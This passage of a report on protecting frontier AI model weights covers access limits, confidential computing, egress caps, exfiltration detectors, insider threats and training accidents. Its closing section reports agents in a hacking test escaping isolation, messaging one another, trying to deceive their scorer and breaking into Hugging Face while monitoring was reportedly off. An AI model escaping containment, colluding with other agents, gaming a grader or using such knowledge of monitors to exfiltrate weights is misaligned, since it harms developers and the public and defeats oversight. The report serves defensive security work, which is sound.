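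The team then moves the remaining copies into a few stores with strict rules. These rules have to be enforced technically, because people will ignore written ones when they are busy. Anthropic uses a cloud setting that stops anyone from writing weights to storage outside an approved area. Only devices that the company manages and has approved can log in to systems containing weights, and holders of powerful cloud accounts must log in again every hour. The systems also reject sensitive operations from outside approved network locations, so a thief should not be able to use a stolen login from his own computer. RAND's list of controls also includes putting the machines that process weights on a separate part of the network, so that an intruder in the office systems would still have to break into that part.

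Researchers can then no longer copy a model to whichever cluster is idle, and some old programs stop working because they look for the file in its previous location, so people ask for exceptions. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), which describes how the company put its ASL-3 standard into practice, lists "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses to our controls" among the remaining tasks. A chief executive would learn more about these stores from the number of open exceptions and the age of the oldest than from the list of controls.

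### Using a model without reading its file

Because few people need to read the whole weights file, RAND included "copy-resistant interfaces" among the defences for SL3. Such an interface is a service that runs the model for its users without giving them access to the file. A researcher sends it a question, a batch of test questions or instructions for a training run, and gets back answers or scores. An intruder who takes over the researcher's account can still misuse the model but cannot download it, because the service has no command for that.

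Researchers who study the calculations inside a model lose the most, since they need the intermediate numbers the model produces as it runs. If one layer passes on 10,000 two-byte numbers for each token, a request for that layer returns 20,000 bytes per token, while the token itself takes up about two. A service that sent these results to a laptop would let out about 10,000 times as much data as one that sent only text. Researchers can avoid sending out that much data by running their analysis next to the model and taking away only the graph. Engineers who make models run faster also have a fair claim to direct access, though perhaps only to an older or smaller model.

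A security team can judge its progress by counting the people and programs that still read the weights file directly. Any new one should set off an alert. In February 2026 Anthropic considered a trial in which all work with its models, including research and training, would go through interfaces of this kind. According to Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026), an archive of its plans, this was one of seven candidates for ambitious security projects, and the company chose two other projects. At least some of its staff were presumably still working with the raw weights.

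### Encryption and confidential computing

Encrypting the weights in storage and in transit is routine and cheap. The developer scrambles the file with a key, keeps the key in a separate hardened device and releases it only to approved services. Someone who steals a disk or taps a cable between data centres gets nothing usable, but an intruder who takes over an approved service gets readable weights, because the service has to decrypt them to run the model. The developer may be able to detect the intrusion from the log of key requests, for instance if it shows a request when no model was starting.

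Protecting the weights while a model is running is much harder. It is possible to calculate with encrypted numbers, but the known methods are far too slow for a large model, so the weights have to be readable somewhere. Confidential computing is meant to make that place as small as possible. The processor encrypts or isolates the memory it uses so that even the machine's administrator cannot read it.

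The developer also needs to know that the right software is running there before it hands over the key. When the machine starts, the chip computes a short fingerprint of the software it has loaded, signs it with a secret that the manufacturer built in, and sends the result to the developer's key store. If the signature comes from a genuine chip and the fingerprint matches an approved version, the key store sends the key that decrypts the weights, in a form that only the protected software can read. Changing even one character of the software changes the fingerprint, so the key store will not send the key.

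Confidential computing is most useful to developers that rent their machines, because it could, at least in principle, prevent a provider from reading the weights on a machine it owns. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* argues that weights are at most as secure as the company hosting them. (RSP stands for Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic's frontier safety framework.) Anthropic had promised to withstand corporate espionage teams, but the critique argues that it probably could not withstand those at its own cloud providers. The general point seems right for ordinary rented machines. Anthropic requires its partners to have security controls equivalent to its own, but it has to trust them to apply those controls.

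The technology has known weaknesses. The developer has to trust the chip's manufacturer, whose secrets and software now protect the weights. Attackers can sometimes infer protected data from indirect signs, such as how long a calculation takes, and manufacturers have had to repair a series of such flaws. The protection is weakest against someone who can handle the machine. In 2025 several groups of academic researchers used physical access and fairly cheap equipment to defeat the protections of leading processors. The manufacturers replied that they had not promised to stop such attacks. A cloud provider's technicians have physical access, so the developer still depends on the provider's guards and locks. Finally, the fingerprint only identifies the software that is running, so the chip will run approved software even if that software contains a mistake that exposes the weights.

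This protection slows the system somewhat and is quite inconvenient for engineers, who cannot easily look inside a running program to find out why it crashed. They will notice a failed fingerprint check, because the model does not start, but they will see no sign that someone has extracted a chip's secret.

OpenAI put confidential computing first among the six measures it called for in May 2024. It wanted weights to stay encrypted until they reached the specialised chips that run the model, and each chip to have its own identity, so that a file encrypted for one would be useless on another. The other measures were isolated networks, better physical security in data centres, audits designed for AI, the use of AI in cyber defence, and further research with overlapping layers of protection. These were mainly proposals for the industry, not descriptions of OpenAI's own systems. Anthropic's seven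 candidates of February 2026 included a study of whether the company could use confidential computing throughout its research and development, but Anthropic did not choose that one either.

### Hardening machines and buildings

Attackers may bypass the programs that protect the weights, for example by tampering with a machine's start-up software or with its parts before delivery. Defenders let machines start only with software that carries an approved signature, buy from a short list of suppliers, and remove every program and connection that a machine does not need. Thiergart considers this last step essential at SL5, because a more complex system gives attackers more places to attack. Staff laptops need similar protection, and Anthropic lets only approved programs run on its own.

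In *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, sketches a data centre with very strict physical security. It has thick walls, metal shielding against radio signals and a single entrance for people, electricity and cables. Guards search everyone who leaves, and maintenance staff work in groups of five who watch one another. Training might take place in a separate building with even tighter limits, and someone would then carry the finished weights to the building that serves customers. These measures would make it much harder for a technician to walk out with a copy on a drive. Greenblatt thought maintenance visits might be rare enough to keep the cost manageable, but this seems optimistic for a large cluster, where some part fails nearly every day. Broken seals, unexplained restarts and visits without a work order are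 the usual signs that physical security has failed.

Anthropic has begun to measure how much productivity its researchers would lose under extreme isolation. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the company built prototype environments cut off from outside networks and ran its usual work in them. It gave less attention to the physical controls. In May the company had doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one or two years, but by October it planned to run some finished models in isolated environments "in the near future". Running a finished model in isolation is easier than doing research there, because it needs far fewer outside connections. The company has also added goals for the physical security of data centres, because it is now building its own.

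### Limiting how much data can leave

The large size of the weights helps the defender only if something slows the file on its way out. An egress limit does this with equipment at the edge of the protected network that counts outgoing data and slows or blocks anything above a cap. It may allow short bursts so that customers aren't delayed at busy times, as long as it enforces a daily total. In the most robust version, the cable cannot carry more than the permitted amount, so the limit holds even if an intruder controls every computer inside the network.

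Take a model with one trillion parameters at one byte each, which fills one terabyte. Suppose that the cluster running it may send out 100,000 tokens a second. Each token is an entry in a fixed vocabulary, and two bytes are roughly enough to identify it. The cluster can therefore send

100,000 × 2 bytes × 86,400 seconds ≈ 17 GB a day,

and an intruder who used all of this to copy the weights would need 1,000 / 17.28 ≈ 58 days. If he could compress the file to a quarter of its size, he would need about 14 days. A successful model runs on many clusters, however, and each one has a copy.

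| Clusters whose outflow an intruder can combine | Data leaving per day | Time to copy 1 TB | Time with fourfold compression |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17 GB | 58 days | 14 days |
| 100 | 1.7 TB | 14 hours | 3.5 hours |

If each cluster has its own cap on outgoing data, a thief could stay under every cap and still copy the whole model overnight by taking part of it from each cluster. The cap therefore belongs where traffic from all the machines holding the weights comes together. If the clusters are in different cities and no such point exists, each needs a share of a single cap for the whole model. That cap also has to cover all outgoing data, including logs, backups, error reports and answers to customers.

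The developer can also work backwards from the delay it wants. Suppose it wants copying the weights, even compressed to 250 GB, to take four months, which is roughly how far the best closed models lead open ones. All the clusters together could then send out only about 2 GB a day, an eighth of what a single cluster sends in the example.

A cap that strict would put most developers out of business unless they could serve the same customers with far less outgoing data. Greenblatt suggests several ways to reduce it. The developer can avoid sending out the customer's own question and any reasoning that the customer never sees. Researchers who use the model heavily can work on machines in the same building. The largest saving would come from running a weaker model, whose theft the developer could accept, on both sides of the boundary. Both copies predict the next token, and the strong model inside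 then sends only enough information to correct the prediction, which is almost nothing when the prediction is right.

Greenblatt thinks it plausible, though optimistic, that this would reduce each token to a tenth of a bit. The 100 clusters together would then send about 11 GB a day, and copying the uncompressed weights would take three months instead of 14 hours. At one bit per token it would take nine days. Greenblatt is not a security expert, and he gives the scheme about a 25 per cent chance of cheaply ensuring that nobody can take the weights without getting past the building's physical security. He gives it about a 60 per cent chance of being at least a useful line of defence.

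Another approach is to make most outgoing traffic useless to a thief. Weights don't look like the sensible answers customers expect. In *Using an LLM perplexity filter to detect weight exfiltration*, Karvonen (2024) therefore proposed having a language model check whether outgoing text looks like something a language model would write. He calculated that even if one gigabyte a day got past the filter, two terabytes of weights would take 2,000 days to copy out, or somewhat less with compression.

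Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) developed a stricter test in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*. They estimate how likely each token is to have come from the intended model, and use this to calculate the most information an intruder could hide in the traffic. If such a check left the intruder only 1 per cent of the outflow from 100 clusters, he would again need 58 days to copy out the weights. The method does not protect against a model that reveals its own weights as part of its intended behaviour.

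Rinberg and colleagues note that Anthropic has adopted upload limits. In May 2025 the company called its first version "preliminary" and expected to lower the limits over time. It first had to learn where its data was going, which also helped it detect intrusions. Since then it has built a prototype that checks whether answers to customers come from a particular set of weights. While developing it, Anthropic began attaching a digital signature to all the tokens that pass between its internal systems, which has revealed one rare and harmless fault. The main purpose was to detect tampering with a model, but Rinberg and colleagues use the same kind of check against theft.

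An egress limit does not stop someone from carrying a drive out of the building, and as Greenblatt acknowledges, an intruder might use the model without copying it out. Researchers have to wait for large files and ask permission to move a checkpoint to another data centre. The limit is probably failing if traffic stays close to the cap while the number of customers has not changed, or if two independent counters disagree, which is why Greenblatt recommends several separate monitoring systems on the same cable.

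The limit also only slows a thief down, so the developer has to notice the theft before the copying is finished. METR took about three weeks to notice that a thief was spending its credits. A developer that was equally slow would catch a thief who needed 58 days to copy the weights, but not one who needed 14.

### Hiring people to break in

A developer can test its defences by paying skilled outsiders to attack them. The testers agree on limits with the company and sometimes start with an ordinary employee's account, assuming that a real attacker would eventually get one. Their target can be a dummy file the same size as the weights, so that a successful theft does no damage. If staff aren't told about the test, it also measures how long they take to notice an attack. Testing takes up the time of the engineers who must repair the weaknesses it finds, and it can interrupt other work. It does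 little good if the same weaknesses are still there a year later.

The company should also test its alarms, because a lack of alerts can mean that an alarm is broken. From May 2025 to April 2026, about 50,000 people who rated answers for Anthropic's contractors used its models without the filters that block help with biological weapons. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's document, the setting that turned off the filters also turned off the record of what they would have caught. This failure did not involve weights, but an alarm on outgoing data could fail in the same way. If the team regularly sends out a large, worthless file, it will know within a day whether the alarm works.

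Anthropic says it regularly hires testers to attack its systems, and that outside auditors suggested important improvements to its early plans for ASL-3. It also sets decoys, which no employee has a reason to touch, so any contact with one suggests an intruder. Hired testers must obey the law and usually finish within weeks, so passing their tests is better evidence of protection against criminal gangs than against intelligence agencies.

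### What developers say they have built

The developers themselves are the source for almost everything known about their defences.

| Date | Developer | Measures it reports | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | OpenAI | Research systems connect only to listed internet addresses; several people approve access to weights | In use |
| May 2025 | Anthropic | Egress limits, approved software only on staff devices, extra review of changes to sensitive code | In use; egress limits preliminary |
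| Spring 2026 | Anthropic | Clusters block outgoing connections by default; fewer accounts with permanent access to weights; internal services verify each other | In use |
| October 2026 | Anthropic | Isolated working environment; check that answers come from the right weights | Prototypes |
| July 2027 | Anthropic | Most of a list of further security improvements | Target |

OpenAI's account describes its measures in 2024, before GPT-6 Astra reached OpenAI's Critical level for cybersecurity, so those measures are a poor guide to what the company needs now. The levels in Google DeepMind's framework show how much protection Google DeepMind thinks its models need, but not how much it has put in place.

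Anthropic has published more than the others, including some unflattering details. By May 2025 it had added more than 100 controls, and 5.2 per cent of its employees worked on security or related work, just inside its target of 5 to 10 per cent. In April 2026 it decided that its exposure was growing faster than its defences. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how the company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and stopped work on most new features until each team had met set criteria. Most teams had done so by early summer.

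Almost a year after ASL-3 came into force, that effort produced the rule that clusters block outgoing connections by default. Before then, some clusters had presumably allowed them by default. Anthropic's two leaks of March 2026 had also come from permissive defaults.

The February and August 2026 Risk Reports list the same ten notable controls on weights. The public version of the August report leaves out caveats on six of them and does not identify which ones. Withholding such details from attackers is reasonable, but it also keeps outsiders from telling whether a caveat is trivial or serious.

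Both reports say ASL-3 is not meant to stop the most capable state attackers or "sophisticated insiders", a term that covers anyone who has or can request access to the systems that process weights. The August report adds that no frontier developer can yet stop those state attackers. Anthropic expects protecting the weights to get harder, partly because it keeps adding computers from providers whose security varies. As it makes distillation and the misuse of customer accounts more difficult, stealing the weights also becomes more attractive by comparison.

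## Managing staff, contractors and suppliers who have access

Even a well-guarded developer must let some people move checkpoints, repair servers and change the software that protects the weights. These insiders can cause a loss for very different reasons, so a measure that stops one may not stop another.

### Four kinds of insider

Some employees steal for gain, as Linwei Ding did at Google while he was setting up his own company. Such a thief usually wants to keep his job and stay out of prison, so monitoring can deter him as well as catch him. RAND therefore advises developers to tell staff that all use of the weights is monitored.

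Other insiders work for a state, sometimes without knowing it. RAND points out that a recruiter can hide his employer and his purpose. He might tell an employee who thinks AI is advancing too fast that a stolen file will help to slow it down. Or he might ask for a small favour, such as a copy of one harmless document, and then threaten to report the employee for it. A capable agency can also train people for years and have them apply for jobs. Vetting applicants may catch someone an agency has planted, but it will miss an employee recruited years after joining. Requiring two people to make any copy of the weights helps in both cases. It also gives employees some protection, because there is less point in threatening someone who can't copy the weights alone.

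RAND attributes a large share of insider risk to careless insiders who mean no harm. Deterrence has little effect on people who don't know they are making a mistake. Safer default settings and removing unused access help more. RAND also wants staff to be able to report a lost laptop easily and without blame. An employee who expects a reprimand may spend a day looking for the laptop before telling anyone.

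Some people leak on principle, because they think that everyone should have the model or that the company is hiding a danger. They will probably pass a background check, and the threat of prosecution may not stop them. Limiting access reduces what they can take, and a company that acts on complaints gives them less reason to take anything. A developer should treat a leaked document about a hazard very differently from leaked weights, because the law may protect the person who disclosed the document and the disclosure may prevent an accident.

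### Controls from the first day to the last

RAND's benchmark for SL3, its level of protection against criminal gangs and insiders, allows at most 100 people to run their own programs on the weights, through a connection that restricts how much data comes out. Up to 50 people may work with the weights directly on an isolated network, and up to 20 may make copies. All permissions lapse unless someone renews them. RAND's experts disagreed about numbers this low, so the figures are better read as a sign of scale than as exact thresholds.

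**Two-person approval** comes from the handling of nuclear weapons. The American military's version requires each person to be able to recognise an incorrect or unauthorised step by the other. A manager who approves requests he does not understand would fail this test. The company should choose the approver, since a thief would pick a friend or somebody busy. RAND requires two approvals for changes to sensitive code and warns against any command that lets an engineer skip them. At SL4 it adds a delay of about 24 hours, so that an intruder who controls two employees' accounts cannot propose and approve a change overnight.

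Managers easily expect too much of **vetting**. People who were reliable when they were hired may later run into debt, fall ill or come to hate their employer. At SL3, RAND recommends background checks for all employees, and extensive screening every six months for those who can reach the weights or other sensitive systems. For direct access at SL4, it recommends something like the US Personnel Reliability Program, which screens the people who handle nuclear weapons and keeps assessing them afterwards. In the 1970s and 1980s, the programme removed a few per cent of its certified members every year, according to figures collected by the physician Herbert Abrams.

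Colleagues may notice such changes, but they often keep quiet. Matthew Bunn and Scott Sagan, in *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* (2014), warn managers not to assume that anyone will act on warning signs. Bruce Ivins, the army scientist whom the FBI held responsible for the anthrax letters of 2001, kept his access to anthrax although he had told people about his disturbed state of mind. According to a Defense Department report cited by RAND, people had noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest in almost 40 per cent of cases in which an employee was convicted of taking data out. In the rest, apparently nobody noticed anything, so a developer also needs **monitoring** that does not depend on colleagues. RAND combines automatic alerts, such as for a jump in data volume, with staff who read a sample of the records. The Ding case at Google shows that someone also has to search past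 logs once a suspicion arises.

**Device rules** block simple ways to take model weights out of the company. At SL3 the company blocks unapproved USB devices and keeps personal phones off its network unless they meet its security rules. At SL4 it bans phones and laptops from the area around the machines that hold the weights. Staff who travel should carry a laptop with no access to sensitive systems, because border officials and people who break into hotel rooms can gain access to a device that its owner thinks is safe.

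**Removal of access** has to cover everything a departing employee could use, including badges, stored keys, open sessions and accounts on suppliers' systems. Carnegie Mellon University's *Common Sense Guide to Mitigating Insider Threats*, which RAND recommends, also advises employers to review a departing employee's recent activity, because people who steal files often do it in the weeks around their resignation. Employers also have to remove old access when someone changes teams, which is easier to forget because the person still works there.

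### Cutting 1,000 readers to 50

Suppose a developer cuts the number of people who can read its model weights from 1,000 to 50. Another 100 can still run their own programs on the weights through a restricted connection, and the remaining 850 use a service that returns only answers and scores. The figures below are also invented.

| | 1,000 readers | 50 readers |
|---|---|---|
| Chance per year that at least one reader steals or leaks the weights | 9.5% | 0.5%, or 2% if attackers concentrate on them |
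| False alerts per day | 10 | One every two days |
| Research time lost | None | 2.75% |
| Chance that a reader notices a damaged or altered file | 99% | 22%, or 91% with assigned checkers |

The first row assumes that each person who can read the weights has a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of stealing or leaking them, deliberately or by mistake. Cutting the number of these people from 1,000 to 50 reduces the total risk almost twentyfold if the risk per person stays the same. But a spy will then concentrate on those 50. If this makes each of them four times as risky, the total falls only to about a fifth of its original level.

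Monitoring also improves when fewer people can read the weights. If 1 per cent of accounts do something unusual on an ordinary day, a security team monitoring 1,000 accounts has about ten false alarms a day to investigate. With 50 accounts, it has about one every two days and has time to ask the person what happened.

The protection from the restricted connection also depends on how many people have access to it. RAND suggests a quota of one gigabyte a month for each researcher. With that quota, all 1,000 people together could remove a one-terabyte model in a month, whereas 100 people would need ten months. In either case, everyone would have to cooperate, or an intruder would have to control all their accounts.

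The loss of research time is modest on average but very uneven. The estimate assumes that, of the 950 people who lose direct access, the 200 who study the model's internal calculations or try to make it run faster lose 10 per cent of their time, and the other 750 lose 1 per cent. Together they lose 27.5 person-years of work each year. RAND notes that popular software for debugging and for studying a model's internals gives full access to the weights, so these teams would need new tools.

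Restricting access also leaves fewer people to spot mistakes. If each person with access has a 0.5 per cent chance of noticing that a file is damaged or that someone has altered it, 1,000 people will almost certainly find the fault, but 50 probably won't. The company can make up most of the difference by giving ten of the 50 the job of checking. If each checker has a 20 per cent chance of finding the fault, the chance that at least one of the 50 finds it rises to 91 per cent. This assumes that they look independently, which they won't if they all use the same checklist. People who lost direct access may still notice the model behaving strangely, so they need a way to report it and someone among the 50 who will investigate.

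### Screening by nationality

On 29 April 2026, Senators Jim Banks and Chuck Grassley wrote to nine American AI companies about Chinese espionage. The standard letter, which Banks's office published in *Senator Banks Raises Concerns Over Chinese Espionage Targeting U.S. Artificial Intelligence Sector* (2026), contains nine questions. Several would be useful whatever one thinks of nationality, such as how many people have privileged access to the weights and how that number has changed. Others ask how many Chinese nationals each company employs, how many of those have privileged access, and which roles the company considers too sensitive for them to hold.

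To justify singling out China, the senators cited Ding's conviction, Chinese programmes that pay researchers abroad to pass on their work, and a 2025 report. According to that report, China's security ministry targets ethnic Chinese as a matter of policy, and people with family or money in China are especially easy to pressure. Eleven senators had gone further in January, when they urged the energy secretary to ban Chinese citizens from the national laboratories. According to New Kerala's *US Senators Demand Ban on Chinese Citizens at National Labs* (2026), they argued that vetting cannot be enough because Chinese law obliges citizens to help the intelligence services. This argument is serious because vetting tests whether an employee is honest, and an honest person may still give in when the police visit his parents.

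But the senators' evidence shows why nationality is a poor test. If Chinese intelligence targets ethnic Chinese people in general, its targets include many American citizens, whom a rule based on nationality would miss. A rule that covered them would discriminate by ancestry. Spies also have other motives. RAND's examples include Ana Montes, an American intelligence analyst who spied for Cuba because she opposed American policy in Central America, and Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent who said he spied for money.

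A ban would have kept Ding out, and it may well remove some risk. Suppose that 100 of the 1,000 readers in the example above are Chinese nationals, each five times as likely to steal the weights as each of the other readers. Barring all 100 would remove 36 per cent of the expected thefts. Cutting the readers to 50, with the same mix of nationalities, would remove 95 per cent if the risk per person did not change. The ban would remove more risk than the cut only if Chinese nationals were more than 171 times as likely to steal as the other readers. A company could do both, but a ban would remove much less risk after the cut.

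American employers generally may not discriminate by national origin. Federal law also protects citizens, refugees and most people who recently became permanent residents from discrimination by citizenship status, unless a law, regulation or government contract requires it. In 2023 General Motors paid $365,000 to settle a Justice Department claim that it had demanded unnecessary documents from permanent residents while trying to comply with export rules. Yet those rules can require a company to take nationality into account, because showing controlled technology to a foreign employee in California counts as exporting it to that person's country. The company may need a licence if the employee is a Chinese national.

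The loss of talent is real but hard to measure. Sheehan and Zhuang (2025), in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, traced 100 leading researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019. Six years later, 87 were still at American institutions and ten had gone to Chinese ones. One of the ten was Yang Zhilin, who founded Moonshot AI, the developer of Kimi K3. He may have left for reasons unrelated to suspicion, but his departure shows how much losing one researcher can matter. During those six years, many American prosecutions of Chinese researchers collapsed, and in a 2021 survey 42 per cent of university researchers who identified as Chinese felt that the government had racially profiled them. Most of the 100 stayed despite this, so moderate restrictions might drive few people out. Sheehan and Zhuang worry more about researchers who now never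 come to the United States.

In June 2026 the US Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees, from the company's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. The rule was so blunt that Anthropic, which could not screen its users by nationality, switched both models off for everyone. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company believed the government was worried about a method of bypassing Fable's safeguards. That concern did not involve Anthropic's staff. The department lifted the restrictions on 30 June.

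Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* proposes vetting people according to what they can access. Most foreign employees would need only a check of immigration status and government watch lists. Those who use unreleased models or run tests on weapons-related knowledge would answer questions about regular travel, business ties and continuing contact with foreign officials. The few who could move raw weights or disable safeguards would undergo vetting close to that for a security clearance. American arms-export rules already allow a similar approach for some transfers. But the government's policy is to deny licences for Chinese nationals, so a developer might still have to keep them away from some weapons tests.

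This approach is better targeted, but it also has problems. Questions about family and travel will fall mostly on the people a ban would exclude, although they at least get a chance to answer. California law gives applicants the right to a copy of some background reports, and one specialist told the Senate that this can prevent companies from checking for foreign influence at all. Interviews also can't rule out future coercion. To guard against that, a developer is better off making sure that no single person, of any nationality, can take the weights.

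### Suppliers and partners

Employees of contractors and partner companies can be insiders too, even though the developer did not hire them. RAND's SL3 rules bar third-party services from accessing the weights and require any supplier that could reach sensitive material to be about as secure as the developer. Few small suppliers could meet that standard, so it is often cheaper to have their staff work in the developer's own systems, on the developer's laptops.

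| Partner | What it needs | What to withhold | What has gone wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data-labelling firm | Answers to rate | Details of unreleased models | Hackers reportedly took Anthropic's pattern for model addresses from Mercor |
| Evaluator | Unreleased models, often without filters | The weights file; access between tests | A thief used METR's key to public models for three weeks |
| Cloud host | The machines that run the model | Decryption keys, where the hardware allows it | A stolen Microsoft key opened customers' email |
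| Early-access customer | Answers from the model | A copy of the weights | A customer's employee leaked Mistral's model |

Evaluators are the hardest group to manage because they have to see what a model does without its filters, and giving them too little access makes their tests less reliable. A developer can reasonably limit where and how long they work, but it should not use security as an excuse to limit what they may ask the model.

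A developer could use the following procedure for all four kinds of partner. The time limits are suggestions.

1. **Request.** One employee applies on the partner's behalf, states what the work requires and gives an end date. That employee remains responsible for the access until it ends.
2. **Review.** The security team examines the partner and the partner's own suppliers. In 2022 intruders reached Okta, a company that manages logins, through one of its vendors, and RAND reports that this gave them access to 366 companies.
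3. **Grant.** Two people approve the access. Each user gets a personal account with a physical security key, and can reach only the data or model that the work requires. A secret web address does not count as protection, as the Mythos case showed.
4. **Limit.** The account has a cap on volume and spending. It expires after 90 days unless the responsible employee renews it.
5. **Log.** The developer keeps the records on its own systems and names someone to investigate alerts. The contract requires the partner to report a suspected breach within 24 hours and promises not to penalise it for a prompt report.
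6. **End.** When the work ends or a user leaves the partner, the developer closes the account and cancels its keys the same day. It then tries the old login to make sure that it fails, reviews the last month's activity and obtains written confirmation that the partner has deleted its copies.

Staff changes at a partner are the most likely weak point, because the developer only learns of them if someone at the partner remembers to report them. Requiring the partner to confirm a list of current users every month would catch most of the changes it forgets to report. If the partner does not reply, those users' accounts should close automatically.

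### When security silences critics

Managers can use secrecy rules as a reason to punish someone who embarrasses them. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher on OpenAI's team for controlling future superhuman AI, believes this happened to him. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in June 2024 that he had written an internal memo calling OpenAI's security far too weak to stop foreign states from stealing weights or research secrets. After a serious security incident, he said, he sent the memo to a couple of board members, and HR then gave him a formal warning and told him it was racist to worry about spying by the Chinese Communist Party.

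OpenAI dismissed Aschenbrenner in April 2024, officially for leaking. By his account, the leak was a brainstorming document about future safety and security measures, which he had shared with three outside researchers after removing what he considered sensitive. He said the company told him that it had dismissed him, rather than warning him again, because of his memo on the company's security. OpenAI denied this. A spokeswoman told the New York Times that the company appreciated his concerns and that raising them "did not lead to his separation". She also disputed his description of the company's security and said that it had dealt with the incident, and told the board about it, before he joined. The incident Aschenbrenner had described happened after his memo, so the two sides may have been talking about different events.

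Outsiders cannot tell who is right. He may have broken a reasonable rule, and many companies would object to an employee sending internal plans to outsiders. But other employees could not tell either, and some may have concluded that writing to the board about security was risky, which would harm the developer even if the dismissal was justified.

When someone who recently raised a concern faces discipline for a security breach, a person outside the management they criticised should review the case. The reviewer should have access to the evidence and the power to stop a dismissal, and should check whether the company punished others for similar breaches. The company should keep a written list of people, including board members, to whom any employee may always take a security concern, so that nobody has to guess whether sending a memo is an offence. At SL4, RAND also recommends clear instructions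 for going outside the company to report suspected illegitimate access, for example to the FBI if a senior official is involved.

Monitoring needs similar limits. Staff who think the security team reads their messages for signs of disloyalty will stop discussing problems in writing. The company can log every access to the weights without searching private conversations for criticism, and can require a second approval from someone outside management before an investigator opens anyone's messages. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that research secrets can leak in conversation, so some restriction on what staff discuss is unavoidable. A workable rule would let staff discuss how a method works only within the project, but let them raise safety concerns with a safety reviewer who has clearance for every project.

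Fair treatment also reduces the insider threat. In 2005 the US Secret Service and Carnegie Mellon published a study of 49 cases in which insiders sabotaged computer systems. In 92 per cent of cases, the attack followed a bad experience at work, such as a dismissal or a dispute with a manager.

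## Running dangerous training and tests without an accident

A training run or a test can cause an accident even when a developer's staff are loyal, well treated and doing their jobs. Researchers at OpenAI had a small accident of this kind in 2019, after they reorganised some code.

### The reversed reward

The researchers were training a language model to continue passages of text in a positive tone. People rated samples of its writing, a second model learned to predict their ratings, and the training program adjusted the first model to earn higher predicted ratings. A model trained only for ratings can drift into nonsense that happens to score well, so the researchers subtracted a penalty for departing from natural language. The program should therefore have maximised

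predicted rating − penalty.

According to *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler and colleagues, 2019), a refactor, which is a change to the structure of code that should not affect what it does, reversed the sign of the reward. Normally this would have produced gibberish, because the program would have favoured unnatural language as well as bad ratings. But the same bug also reversed the sign of the penalty. The two reversals apparently cancelled each other out for the penalty, so that the program maximised

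−predicted rating − penalty.

The model learned to write fluent text of the kind that raters liked least. The researchers had told raters to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, so the model soon wrote only sexually explicit text, even when the opening passage was innocent.

The run continued overnight while the researchers slept, and they discovered the problem only after it had finished. The raters had no way to stop it. Ziegler and colleagues suggest that any of them could have done so with something like Toyota's Andon cord, a rope that any worker can pull to halt the assembly line, so the raters were presumably seeing the output. The model could only write text, so the accident wasted little more than a night's computing.

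Ziegler and colleagues also recommended collecting ratings in batches and training the model between batches, instead of doing both continuously. Their main reasons were simpler software and better data, but batching would also have given them a regular chance to read the model's output before continuing.

### OpenAI and Hugging Face

By 2026, developers were testing agents, which are models that run commands and work towards a goal for hours or days. In July, OpenAI ran a hacking test called ExploitGym on several models, with reduced safeguards to measure their full abilities. The agents escaped the test environment and, between 11 and 13 July, broke into parts of Hugging Face, a site for sharing models.

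OpenAI let two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research examine the agents' behaviour. They found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). About 700 of them took part in the attack. Many had tasks that were impossible because of mistakes in the test, and had started looking for ways to deceive the program that scored them.

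OpenAI had assumed that agents without a direct internet connection were isolated. In fact they shared an internal service, which gave them a way to reach each other and eventually the outside world. OpenAI's technical report on the incident lists several occasions on which staff could have discovered this:

- In late May, an internal team saw an agent exchanging messages with others, and cases of agents reaching the internet without permission.
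- On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to the hacking test and saw that agents were passing messages, but the on-call staff advised that the test need not stop.
- On 4 July, the agents' activity overloaded the shared service, which went down. The next day, responders found that agents had gained an administrator's control over it.

OpenAI took the service offline, fixed the weaknesses it had found and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July. By 8 July agents had reached the internet again through a different weakness.

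The on-call staff could have stopped the test on 27 June, and the responders on 5 July had even more reason to keep it stopped. But the leaders of incident response did not yet realise that the agents were communicating, or why it mattered, although two groups of their colleagues had seen it. Each group knew part of what was happening, as in Vaughan's account of NASA. The decision on 27 June also resembles normalization of deviance, since agents had been misusing the service for weeks without any known harm.

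The agents had been active against Hugging Face since May. The Straits Times' *OpenAI's rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses* reports that Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, an independent researcher, found evidence that on 13 May they had compromised two user accounts and sent the site oddly formatted files, apparently to look for weaknesses. OpenAI had disclosed that an agent used a stolen login that day, but researchers told Reuters that the probing went further than OpenAI had described. Wiedermann-Moeller thinks that noticing the probing in May could have prevented the break-in. Noticing it might not have been enough, since OpenAI's staff saw a more obvious sign in June and let the test continue.

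Reuters also reported that monitoring systems had been disconnected in some earlier tests. *US House Democrats press Anthropic, OpenAI about rogue AI agents* (Rozen, 2026) reported that twenty-nine members of Congress cited this when they wrote to OpenAI in August. The passage quoted in *An OpenAI model left notes about how to evade containment* attributes the claim to one unnamed person and does not make clear whether staff or agents disconnected the monitoring. Either way, someone should have noticed that the monitoring was off and stopped the test. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's rogue agent went on a hacking spree that lasted days*, Reuters' sources also said that OpenAI runs many tests at once, which makes them hard for staff to watch.

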